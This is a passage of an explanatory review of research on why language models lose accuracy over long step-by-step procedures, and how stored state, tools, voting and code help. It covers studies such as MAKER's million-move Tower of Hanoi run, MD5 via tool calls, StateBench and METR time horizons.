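Almost any failure can be attributed to unfamiliar data after the fact. If a model succeeds on 100 steps and fails on 200, proponents of this view can say that training covered the first length but not the second, and nobody can check without access to the training data. For the view to be informative, its proponents have to specify what counts as unfamiliar before the test.

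This view explains results best when researchers know the training lengths. Accuracy for the copying networks, the written-out shuffles, and Li and colleagues' small shuffling models stayed high up to about the length of the longest training examples, then dropped steeply. The view also correctly predicted difficulty with repetition. Wen and colleagues note that a 2024 theory based on C-RASP identified copying with repeated passages as difficult two years before they tested frontier models.

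Predictions about format have a mixed record. All seven models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested counted random strings more accurately than common English words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, whereas familiarity alone would predict the reverse. This is perhaps because random strings are easier to tell apart. In two checks of samples of OLMo's training data, the researchers also found no source for the wrong numbers it gave most often.

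A more direct test would fine-tune copies of the same model on procedures of up to 20, 40 and 80 steps, keeping the total number of steps in the training data equal. If accuracy depends on familiar length, each copy should stay accurate up to about its own maximum and fail soon afterwards. If the cause is a steady rate of small errors, accuracy should decline smoothly, with no extra drop at the training length. If the cause is an architectural ceiling, all three copies should fail at about the same length. Repeating the test with new symbols and layouts, chosen in advance by how often they appear in an open training set, would show whether accuracy also depends on familiar formats.

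## Do written working, tools and stored state remove the decline?

A model can complete much longer procedures when its state is stored outside its hidden activations, in written working, a tool or a saved record. In the most extreme case, one such system made more than a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. But storing the state is rarely enough by itself. The largest gains also needed a way to catch wrong steps, or a program that kept earlier steps out of the prompt.

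Whether a written record of the state should help depends on why accuracy declines. If the cause is the network's fixed depth, any complete record should help, because each run of the network then has to compute only one update. If long inputs weaken attention, a record should help only if it replaces the earlier text. If errors accumulate, accuracy will keep falling even with a record, unless single steps become more accurate. If models have learned to handle only familiar lengths, they may fail on a long written trace even though it contains every state, but they should succeed on a series of short, separate problems.

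Written working alone has had mixed results. With reasoning, models could add up much longer lists, but the median model's counting capacity did not change. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested still failed at about the same number of disks when they could use the algorithm as a scratchpad.

### Four remedies

The remedies differ in how much of the procedure they leave to the model:

| Remedy | What carries out each step | What keeps the state and the place | What it still tests |
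|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the working | The model | The model, in its own text | The whole procedure |
| Calling a tool for each operation | The tool | The model, in the conversation | The order of the steps and the copying of values |
| Splitting the procedure into fresh calls | The model | A surrounding program | Single steps |
| Writing code that runs the algorithm | The computer | The computer | Whether the model can state the algorithm |

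Only the first remedy tests whether the model can execute a whole procedure, and the last remedy doesn't test execution at all. A tool that returns a complete solution, like the solver in the Deterministic Horizon experiments, also belongs in the last row.

External memory can also help the state-space models that the "illusion of state" theorem covers. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Mamba learned to use a search tool that finds every occurrence of a pattern in its input. It then worked through computation graphs with 1,000 nodes, larger than those it was trained on. This fits the architectural view, but it is weak evidence about prompted models because the researchers trained Mamba to use the tool.

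### MD5 with exact tools

MD5 is an algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit code called a digest. A mistake at any step almost always produces a completely different digest, so a model can't guess the result or reach it by a shortcut. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b work through MD5 on short texts.

The state is four whole numbers, a, b, c and d, each between 0 and about 4.3 billion. Each of the 64 rounds takes three tool calls. The first gets the constants for that round, the second combines b, c and d, and the third mixes the result with part of the text to give a new value. The model then shifts the numbers along and inserts the new value, so if the state is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the new value is 9, the state becomes (4, 9, 2, 3). With two calls to set up and two to finish, the procedure takes 196 calls, and almost every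 one depends on earlier results.

In the first condition, the tools did all the arithmetic with ordinary code. The prompt gave the procedure, but the tools kept no record between calls, so the model had to copy the right numbers from earlier results, shift them, and keep track of the round.

Through one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those were correct. That is 62% of the completed runs and 20% of all runs, but the unfinished runs include some that the researchers aborted during development. Through a second provider, 2 of 73 runs produced a digest, and both were wrong.

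Pai and Xian present the successes as evidence against a fundamental limit on the number of steps. The successes do show that a model can carry exact values through 196 calls. But pⁿ also predicts 62% for a model that gets 99.75% of its calls right, so the result doesn't contradict the view that errors accumulate. The study also had no condition without tools, so it can't show how much the tools helped.

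#### The skip from round 40 to round 48

The most common new mistake was in shifting the four numbers. Models also repeated calls, dropped them or stopped early.

In seven long runs, the model went straight from round 39 to round 48. MD5 has four groups of 16 rounds, so the model skipped the second half of the third group. A couple of runs also skipped the second half of the second group. Pai and Xian mention a run that finished in 172 calls, exactly the number that would remain if the model skipped eight rounds of three calls each.

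The absence of this skip from successful runs is less telling than they suggest, because a run that leaves out eight rounds has practically no chance of reaching the right digest. The skip's location is more informative, since slips that were equally likely in every round wouldn't keep removing the same block of eight. The model seems to have lost its place in a repetitive procedure, much as models do when they copy repetitive strings.

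#### Keeping the reasoning in context

gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a channel separate from its replies. The software can send that text back to the model on the next turn or drop it. When Pai and Xian dropped it, success collapsed with the same model, prompt and input. Moving the identical text into the visible replies didn't help, and the model usually looped or stopped within the first 12 to 24 calls.

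Pai and Xian conclude that the reasoning channel acts as the model's working memory. However, the tool results presumably stayed in the conversation in every condition, so the model could still read the numbers it needed. It may instead perform worse when a conversation is laid out differently from those in its training, which would fit the view that models learn familiar formats. They give no success rates for the two altered conditions, so the size of the effect is unclear.

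### MD5 without exact arithmetic

In a harder condition, a second copy of gpt-oss-120b replaced the code behind the tools. It did each calculation three times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the first model received the most common answer. The second copy's typical mistake was to compute a large sum correctly but then subtract 2³² once instead of twice when reducing it to 32 bits.

Voting can fix many such slips if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the worker gets each calculation right 98% of the time. It would get all 128 calculations in the 64 rounds right in 8% of runs. A majority vote of three would be right 99.88% of the time, which would raise the share of runs with perfect arithmetic to 86%.

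Pai and Xian report that the two models together could compute a whole digest, but they don't report how often. When these runs failed, it was nearly always because the first model had mixed up the state, and correcting every arithmetic mistake didn't fix them. So in this test, carrying four numbers from call to call was harder than the arithmetic, even though the numbers were written down.

### A million moves, one call at a time

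*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system in which a program carries the state. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't generate reasoning tokens before it answers.

Each move was a separate call to the model. The prompt contained the position of every disk, the previous move and a simple method, but no moves before the previous one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the program put both into the next prompt.

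The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. Late moves in a long solution are therefore no harder than early ones when the model sees each move in isolation. All four views are consistent with this, since every call is short and requires only one update.

Fresh calls alone would not have been enough, though. The error rate was around one in a thousand for replies of normal length, which gives a 50% chance of completing about 700 moves without an error. MAKER used voting to get further.

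#### How voting extends the horizon

For each move, the program kept asking the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. The wrong answer now wins. Because the winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original. The right answer therefore wins with probability

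1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With k = 1, the first vote decides and the formula gives p. Putting the result into the formula for the 50% horizon gives these numbers of steps:

| Accuracy of one vote | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 56 | 506 |
| 99% | 69 | 6,800 | 670,000 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 690,000 | 690 million |

Requiring a lead of one more vote multiplies the horizon by roughly p/(1 − p), which is about a thousand for a model that is right 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes (k = 3). By their formula, this gives at least a 95% chance of completing a million moves without a mistake if the model errs no more than about once in 270 moves. It also takes fairly little computation, because most moves need only three votes.

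Voting works this well only on single steps. If a model that is 99% accurate on each move wrote out 1,000 moves at a time, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the correct answer would almost never receive a second vote.

#### When the votes agree on a mistake

The formula assumes that repeated attempts fail independently. In two trial runs on 10,000 random moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. But at an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so this check could detect only a strong tendency to repeat errors.

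The full run contained such moves. Move 10,241, for example, needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly read one list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but if the model had made that mistake more than half the time, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such move in a million is enough to ruin the solution.

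MAKER reduced this risk by discarding replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, including those in which a disk was missing or appeared twice. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. A version that accepted long replies and repaired formatting mistakes would have had many more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

These safeguards help explain why voting succeeded here but barely improved Gemma 3 12B's running totals.

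#### How much the program did

The program held the position between calls, kept the moves in order, counted the votes and stopped at the right time. The model applied a rule to one position at a time. This tests execution, because the model had to work out both the move and the new position, but it doesn't test whether the model can carry out a long procedure by itself. Meyerson and colleagues also didn't run the same model with the same rule in one long conversation, which would have shown how much the fresh calls contributed.

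For multiplication, the models also decided how to split each problem into parts, and the system chose both the splits and the answers by vote. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

### When stored state doesn't help

In other Tower of Hanoi experiments, giving models an accurate record of the state didn't help much. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk per tool call. The software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position each time. The models still failed, and at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They tended to return to earlier positions and repeat the moves they had made from there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also found that solving the puzzle in stages didn't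 significantly improve on the Apple group's results.

The looping models had a three-disk example but no general method, so they had to plan the moves as well as carry them out. Their prompt also contained the full history of moves, whereas each MAKER call started with a fresh context. Either difference could explain why these models looped and MAKER didn't, and the size of the gap is uncertain because each model was run only once. An accurate record of the position is evidently not enough for a model without a method for choosing the next move.

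### Replacing the history with the current state

AI agents usually work from a growing transcript of all their past observations and actions. *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) replaces the transcript with a stored state. At each step, the model receives the written procedure, the current state and the latest observation. It reasons, then returns an action and a list of changes to the state. A program checks the changes, applies them and deletes the reasoning.

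They tested this with Gemini 3 Flash in a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves, where the model stores, ships and moves items as messages arrive. A second simulation involved a software repository, in which one action can affect many other items. The scores are the share of required actions that the model got right:

| What the model saw besides the procedure and latest observation | Warehouse, 10 steps | Warehouse, 100 steps | Warehouse, 200 steps | Repository, 10 steps | Repository, 100 steps |
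|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 90% | 84% | 74% | 89% | 53% |
| Summary and last three turns | 100% | 87% | 84% | 93% | 57% |
| State and full history | 100% | 91% | 88% | 100% | 63% |
| State only | 100% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 78% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison, because the model had a stored state in both. Adding the history lowered accuracy on long runs, as both the attention view and self-conditioning would predict. But the prompts also asked for state updates in different ways, so the history may not explain all of the difference. Leaving out the history also didn't help at every length. At 25 steps in the repository, the model scored 94% with the history and 88% without it.

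A shorter prompt helps only if it still contains the state. Badhe and colleagues cut the other systems' prompts to about the same length as their own system's and ran the warehouse task for 100 steps. Accuracy was 18% when the model saw only the most recent turns, 22% when software compressed the history by removing predictable words, and 52% with a short summary.

Stored state slowed the decline but did not remove it. In the repository, accuracy still fell from 100% to 78%. These scores measure accuracy on single actions, so accuracy on whole tasks would be far lower.

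The approach also needs a model that can update the state reliably. Gemma 4 31B scored 42% after 100 steps in the warehouse. In 68% of its failures, it had accidentally deleted or overwritten parts of the state. Badhe and colleagues also note that the model must recognise which facts matter when they first appear, because it can't go back to the history later.

### Explicit state against long context

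Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested a longer procedure and measured where the errors arose. A log records changes to the permissions of several computer services. Some permissions expire, some depend on group membership, and a senior office's decision overrides a junior office's. The prompt states the rules, and the model must decide whether a particular service may act now. The cases come in pairs that differ only in the order of the deciding events or in one detail of them. Half the correct answers are approvals, so guessing scores 50%.

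Models could read either the full log or a state that a separate system had built from it. To build that state, a model turned each log line into a structured update, and ordinary code applied the rules.

With the full log, gpt-oss-120b was right 95% of the time after 256 events and 87% after 1,024, but with the state it was right 99% of the time at both lengths. Repeating the longer test with a different random seed gave 90% with the full log, so the exact gap is uncertain. Qwen2.5 72B, which answered without reasoning, fell from 72% to 55% with the log but scored 94% and 92% with the state.

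The state removed nearly all of the decline, but code had executed the procedure. Guo and Guo therefore also gave two smaller models more of the work. After 256 events, their accuracy was as follows:

| What the model did | Qwen2.5 14B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the correct final state | 83% | 86% |
| Read the state that code built from the structured updates | 80% | 84% |
| Applied the structured updates itself, then read the state | 59% | 58% |
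| Read the full log, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 64% | 73% |

The third row comes closest to testing whether a model can follow an explicit algorithm. The model had the rules, its current table and 16 updates at a time, so it had a written state and didn't need to read a long history. It still did little better than chance. Misreading the log can't explain this, because Qwen2.5 14B had turned all but one of 35,744 log lines into correct updates when it saw them one at a time.

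The models often lost parts of the state when they rewrote it. When Qwen2.5 14B kept its own running notes from the raw log, the final notes mentioned the relevant permission in only 8 of 80 cases, although the model had used 171 of the 256 tokens available. It left out entries that seemed inactive, and they did not reappear in later notes. This resembles the main failure of Gemma 4 31B. MAKER guarded against such losses by rejecting any position in which a disk was missing.

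Preventing the deletion of table entries helped one of the models. When code stored the table and the model could only overwrite entries, Qwen's accuracy rose to about 70%, while phi-4 scored between 53% and 61%. The models evidently also wrote wrong values into the entries they kept.

#### Length or number of updates?

In another test, Guo and Guo varied the length of the log separately from the number of updates to the relevant permission. They measured how well the models' scores separated cases that should be approved from cases that should be refused, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raising the number of relevant updates from 3 to 17 barely changed this measure. Making the log four times longer lowered it by about 0.1, as did including five times as many updates to other permissions.

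This result is good evidence that irrelevant text lowers accuracy by itself. It is weaker evidence that extra steps don't, because the answer depended only on the last relevant update. A model could find that update without working through the earlier ones, which it couldn't do if it had to keep a running total.

After 256 events, a search program that picked out the few relevant log lines once the question arrived worked about as well as the stored state. The main benefit, at least on this task, may therefore come from removing irrelevant text. But the researchers had built the policy's structure into the search, so the model didn't have to decide which lines mattered.

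### Writing code that runs the algorithm

If the model writes code and a computer runs it, the model no longer has to track each step, which removes execution errors. Lawsen, for example, requested short programs for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The model can still get the algorithm wrong, and those mistakes can also become more visible as the input grows.

Guo and Guo asked Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to turn the written policy for their permissions task into a program that applies the update rules. The best of 16 programs was always right on logs of 64 events but only 80% accurate at 256, compared with 98% for the researchers' own program. The model's program ran without execution errors at both lengths, but it mishandled certain combinations of events, which presumably occur more often in longer logs. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even when the rules are executed correctly, because the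 rules themselves can be wrong.

The instructions were partly at fault because they didn't explain what happens when an office reconfirms a permission that another has withdrawn. Adding one sentence raised the best program's accuracy to 93%. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 had got the same point wrong but otherwise wrote the rules correctly. After the researchers changed only how its program handled this case, the program gave the right answer on all 2,000 histories in a separate check.

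## How far the results carry across tasks

Researchers use bracket strings, running totals and the Tower of Hanoi because a program can generate them at any length and check every answer. Hardly anyone needs a language model for these tasks, so the results matter mainly if they predict failures elsewhere. The number of steps by itself is a poor predictor. Models that lose track of a few thousand, or even a few hundred, variable updates can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. How each step changes the state seems to matter more, as does whether the model can write things down and detect its mistakes.

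### Four kinds of update

Petty and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, sort procedures by what each step does to the state. Their benchmark, StateBench, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, gives a model a list of assignments to variables and asks for the final values. The lists have four levels of difficulty:

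| Level | Example | Result | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed variables | x = 4, y = 9 | x is 4 | The only value x ever gets |
| Overwritten variables | x = 4, x = 7, x = 2 | x is 2 | The latest assignment to x |
| Self-referring updates | x = 4, x = x + 7, x = x + 2 | x is 13 | Every update since x last got a fixed value |
| Variables that take one another's values | x = 4, y = 9, z = 1, swap x and y, swap y and z | z is 4 | Every swap that moves the 4 |

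When variables are fixed or overwritten, the model needs only one lookup per variable, however long the list is. When updates depend on a variable's own previous value, the model needs every change but can add them up in any order. It has to apply swaps in order, as in the shuffling problem from the "illusion of state" theorem.

Petty and colleagues matched the four levels closely. They started with lists that contain swaps, then replaced each swap with a simpler update. For example, if x is 4 and y is 9, a swap sets x to 9. The overwritten version replaces the swap with x = 9, and the self-referring version replaces it with x = x + 5. The number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same, so the length of the list can't explain a difference in accuracy between levels.

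The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all released in September 2026. These models did well with fixed and overwritten variables. With self-referring updates and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An assignment takes roughly 15 to 25 tokens, so 10,000 tokens hold about 400 to 700 assignments. (A swap uses three of them, because it needs a temporary variable.)

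Long inputs alone can't explain this result, because the models could handle equally long lists of overwritten variables. LEAPS found a similar gap between recall and state tracking. The theorem about fixed depth doesn't explain the frontier models' failures with self-referring updates either, because Petty and colleagues prove that an idealised transformer can handle such updates in lists of any length.

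Accumulating error fits the results better. A mistake in an update that uses a variable's own previous value carries forward, but when later assignments overwrite the variable, the mistake matters only if it affects the last assignment.

Petty and colleagues don't give the models' reasoning settings or output limits, so it is unclear how much the models wrote down. At 20 tokens per update, a full record would take 8,000 to 14,000 tokens for a 10,000-token input, and 50,000 to 85,000 for a 64,000-token input. Some failures could therefore have occurred because the models reached their output limits or didn't try to record every step.

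### How many steps affect the answer

Petty and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. The median was 8% for fixed and overwritten variables, but about 75% for self-referring updates and swaps.

Sensitivity is a promising predictor because someone can estimate it before giving a new procedure to a model. A stock count that adds and subtracts deliveries has high sensitivity because every entry affects the total, while a log of a parcel's location has low sensitivity if only the latest entry matters. Real code includes both kinds of procedure, since many short Python functions from an existing benchmark had very high measured sensitivity and many others had very low.

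The evidence that sensitivity itself causes errors is weaker. Small networks trained on StateBench did worse on the more sensitive problems among those with swaps. The results for frontier models compare whole levels, which also differ in ways other than sensitivity.

### Is bracket matching a good stand-in?

Bracket matching with limited nesting belongs with the overwritten variables in this scheme, so frontier models should find it fairly easy. But three strong models from late 2025 rapidly lost accuracy on the bracket test. Newer models might do better, since the ones tested on StateBench came out almost a year later. The two tests also require very different answers. A model must give the final values of 2 to 16 variables on StateBench, but one correct character for every input character on the bracket test.

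That contrast, like the copying results, suggests that the models failed the bracket test largely because they lost their place. If so, the test is better evidence about tasks like copying or converting a long list than about state tracking in general. A running total better represents procedures in which every step affects the result. Neither task resembles a procedure in which the model can check its work along the way.

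### The same problem in six formats

StateBench presents each problem in six formats: computer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people in rooms, coloured lights, and "magic numbers" hidden in a text. The last format imitates RULER, an established test of how well models use long inputs. An assignment might appear as "Enter 8 in cell A1" in the spreadsheet format and as a sentence giving the magic number for "hollow" in the magic-number format.

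Petty and colleagues compared the formats using base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models chose among five possible final states, so guessing scores 20%. On problems with fixed variables, small models were nearly perfect in the RULER format but close to chance in the spreadsheet format. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled longer lists in the RULER format than in the spreadsheet format.

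Fixed variables require no state tracking, so the gap must come from how well the models recall information in each format. Extra text doesn't explain it, because the RULER version has wordier assignments with unrelated sentences between them. Familiarity is a more likely reason. A model may therefore fail at a new procedure because of the wording, and rewriting the input is an easy way to check. The effect was strongest in small models, and the researchers don't report it for the frontier models.

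Results from small networks may also be a poor guide to large ones. Petty and colleagues trained networks with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 assignments. The transformers became less accurate on longer lists even with fixed variables, which the frontier models handled well. Gated DeltaNet networks, which are recurrent, stayed accurate on lists of up to 64,000 assignments at every level except swaps.

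### Keeping score without writing it down

*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on self-referring updates, with almost no room for written working. In each problem, three people start with some points, then gain, lose and transfer them. If Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, and then loses 2 and 3, he ends with 12. The prompt asked for only the final number, and the software cut off each answer after 16 tokens.

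Pooled accuracy fell from 44.4% after three updates to 0.8% after 100. The same models got 84.9% of single-step calculations right, so they could usually do the arithmetic.

Some of the low scores come from answers that hit the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit it on all 140 of its longer problems, so its score of zero there doesn't measure its ability to keep track. But truncation can't explain the overall collapse, because after 100 updates, 329 of the 360 answers contained a single number, as the scoring required, and 326 of those numbers were wrong.

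On problems with three to seven updates, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 88.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the limit was raised to 512 tokens, and 12 of the 18 models got every problem right. Raising the limit alone brought accuracy to only 51%, even when the researchers accepted the last number in a longer answer. They didn't test step-by-step reasoning on the longer problems, so the 0.8% figure applies only to models that have to answer almost immediately.

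The type of update mattered here too. Over three to seven updates, the models were right about 90% of the time when each update assigned a new colour, location or status, but only 34% of the time when they had to keep a count of people at a meeting. The two kinds of problem also need different kinds of answer, so the comparison is less controlled than StateBench's.

Irrelevant updates also caused errors. In one version, none of the updates affected the person in the question, so the answer was that person's starting score. Nine of the models, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, gave 95 single-number answers, of which 86 were wrong.

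Hou and colleagues also checked whether their scores predict performance on practical work by comparing them with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ranks models by how well they use software tools. The rank correlation with the leaderboard's overall score was 0.45 for the score-keeping problems and 0.72 for single-step arithmetic. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no reason here to think that the score-keeping problems predict tool use better than single-step arithmetic does. Stronger models tend to do better on all of these tests, which is enough to produce some correlation.

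### Moves and swaps

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) compared two types of update on the same task. People stood in a line and either swapped places or moved a given number of units left or right. The model had to say where one person stood relative to another. Models did better with the numerical moves, even though these required arithmetic.

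The models' written reasoning suggests why. They often added up all of one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2, without tracking the whole line step by step. This shortcut doesn't work for swaps, because where a person ends up depends on who was standing where at the time.

Llama 3 70B shows a similar pattern across tasks. On problems with ten updates, using written reasoning, it correctly answered 98% of questions about lights being switched on and off, where only the last relevant switch matters. It correctly answered 62% of questions about objects that people had swapped, where guessing would score about 33%. Each figure comes from only 50 problems.

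GPT-4o was almost perfect on the main tasks even when the prompt didn't ask it to reason. Its answers grew longer with the number of updates, so it was probably writing out its working anyway. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had to follow more than ten updates. On StateBench's much longer lists, newer models failed with additions as well as swaps, so the advantage of additions may be limited to short procedures.

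### Crochet patterns

A crochet pattern is a procedure for a person to follow, and each row builds on the stitches in the row before. In *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution*, Wardle (2026) showed four models photographs of ten simple crochet objects, such as a circle and a hexagon. Each model described the object, planned how to make it, and wrote a pattern. Wardle then crocheted all 40 patterns by hand. Only four had no errors, and Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote all four.

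Errors in tracking the state tended to carry forward in the same way. A model wrote a faulty row, ended it with the stitch count a correct row would have had, and wrote the next row as if that count were true. In Kimi K3's circle, for example, the second round makes only half as many stitches as the pattern states. Writing down the state doesn't help if the model records the intended state instead of calculating the one its instructions produce.

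The score of four out of 40 does not measure how well models track state, however, because in 32 of the 36 faulty patterns the first error came in the description or the plan, before the model had written any instructions. The most common problem was getting the size wrong, often by miscounting rows in the photograph.

The crochet task also differs from prompts that supply the algorithm, because the models had to devise the procedure and Wardle carried it out. Wardle turned extended reasoning off where possible and set it to low for Gemini. Wardle also knew which model had written each pattern, although many of the failures were too obvious for this to matter much.

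### Easy questions asked four ways

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark, tests whether models are consistent on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

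The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across a family, their scores fell to 80.5–92.4%, averaging 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this gap. If a family counts as correct only when the model gets all four variants right, single-try accuracies of 96% and 98% would produce family scores of 85% and 92%, assuming independent errors. The observed scores are close to that range, so the top models' results don't show that rewording a question confuses them.

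Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so most of the errors were not procedural. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Only eight of the families test whether models can follow symbolic rules. The researchers also kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

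### Why long software tasks are different

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long a skilled person would take to complete them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The horizon on METR's mostly software-based tasks is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

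Individual estimates can be imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes an earlier estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, and the increase from one hour is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

StateBench contrasts sharply with this when both are measured in human time. If a person needed five seconds per assignment, a list of 400 to 700 assignments would take between half an hour and an hour. Even the longest lists in the range where models failed would take about six hours. How long a task takes a person therefore doesn't show whether a model can do it.

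An agent working on software can keep state in files and leave repetitive calculations to programs, so it can complete a long project without carrying out a long procedure itself.

Feedback also helps, because a failed test can reveal a mistake before the agent builds on it. In a small example from Wardle's work, Gemini 3.7 Flash translated crochet patterns written by people into a specialised programming language, and only 7% of its programs compiled. A basic guide to the syntax raised this to 28%, and one round of error messages, together with automatic repairs, raised it to as much as 64%. A program that compiles has valid syntax but may still describe the wrong object.

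Flaws often matter less in software, too. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and an awkward variable name or a slow function may do no harm. In a list of swaps, one mistake usually makes the final state wrong.

These advantages multiply. Suppose a model makes a mistake on one step in 100, finds and fixes nine in ten mistakes, and only one in ten of the remaining mistakes affects the result. The effective error rate per step is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 6,900, although the model is no more accurate on single steps. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a model could fail at a long calculation and still complete a much larger project.

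Training may also explain part of the difference. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has improved models' performance in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers automatically. Models did worse on METR's tasks that require judgement. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks provide little automatic feedback in training or while the model is working, so these results can't separate the two explanations. StateBench answers are easy to check, so training on similar problems might also improve StateBench scores.

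A direct test would be to give agents the same software tasks with and without the ability to run code. If feedback and tools matter most, the agents' horizons should be much shorter when they can't run code.

### What makes a procedure fragile

In this table, "tested" means an experiment varied the feature itself. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from comparing tasks that also differ in other ways.

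| Feature | Evidence | Tested or inferred? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates depend on earlier values | Petty and colleagues | Tested | September 2026 |
| Updates are swaps instead of numerical moves | Rezaee and colleagues | Tested, up to ten updates | 2024 or earlier, superseded |
| The model can't write out its working | Hou and colleagues | Tested, for three to seven updates | 2025 or earlier, superseded |
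| The format is unfamiliar | Petty and colleagues | Format tested, familiarity inferred | Base models with up to 7 billion parameters |
| The output is long and the model can lose its place | Bracket test compared with StateBench | Inferred | Bracket test: late 2025, superseded |
| The model records a state without working it out | Wardle | Inferred | Mid-2026, superseded |
| Mistakes produce no feedback | Wardle, crochet programs | Tested together with automatic repairs | August 2026, superseded |
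| Small errors ruin the result | StateBench compared with software tasks | Inferred | 2026 |
| The model has to succeed on every variant | Kelly and colleagues | Tested | Includes models from November 2026 |
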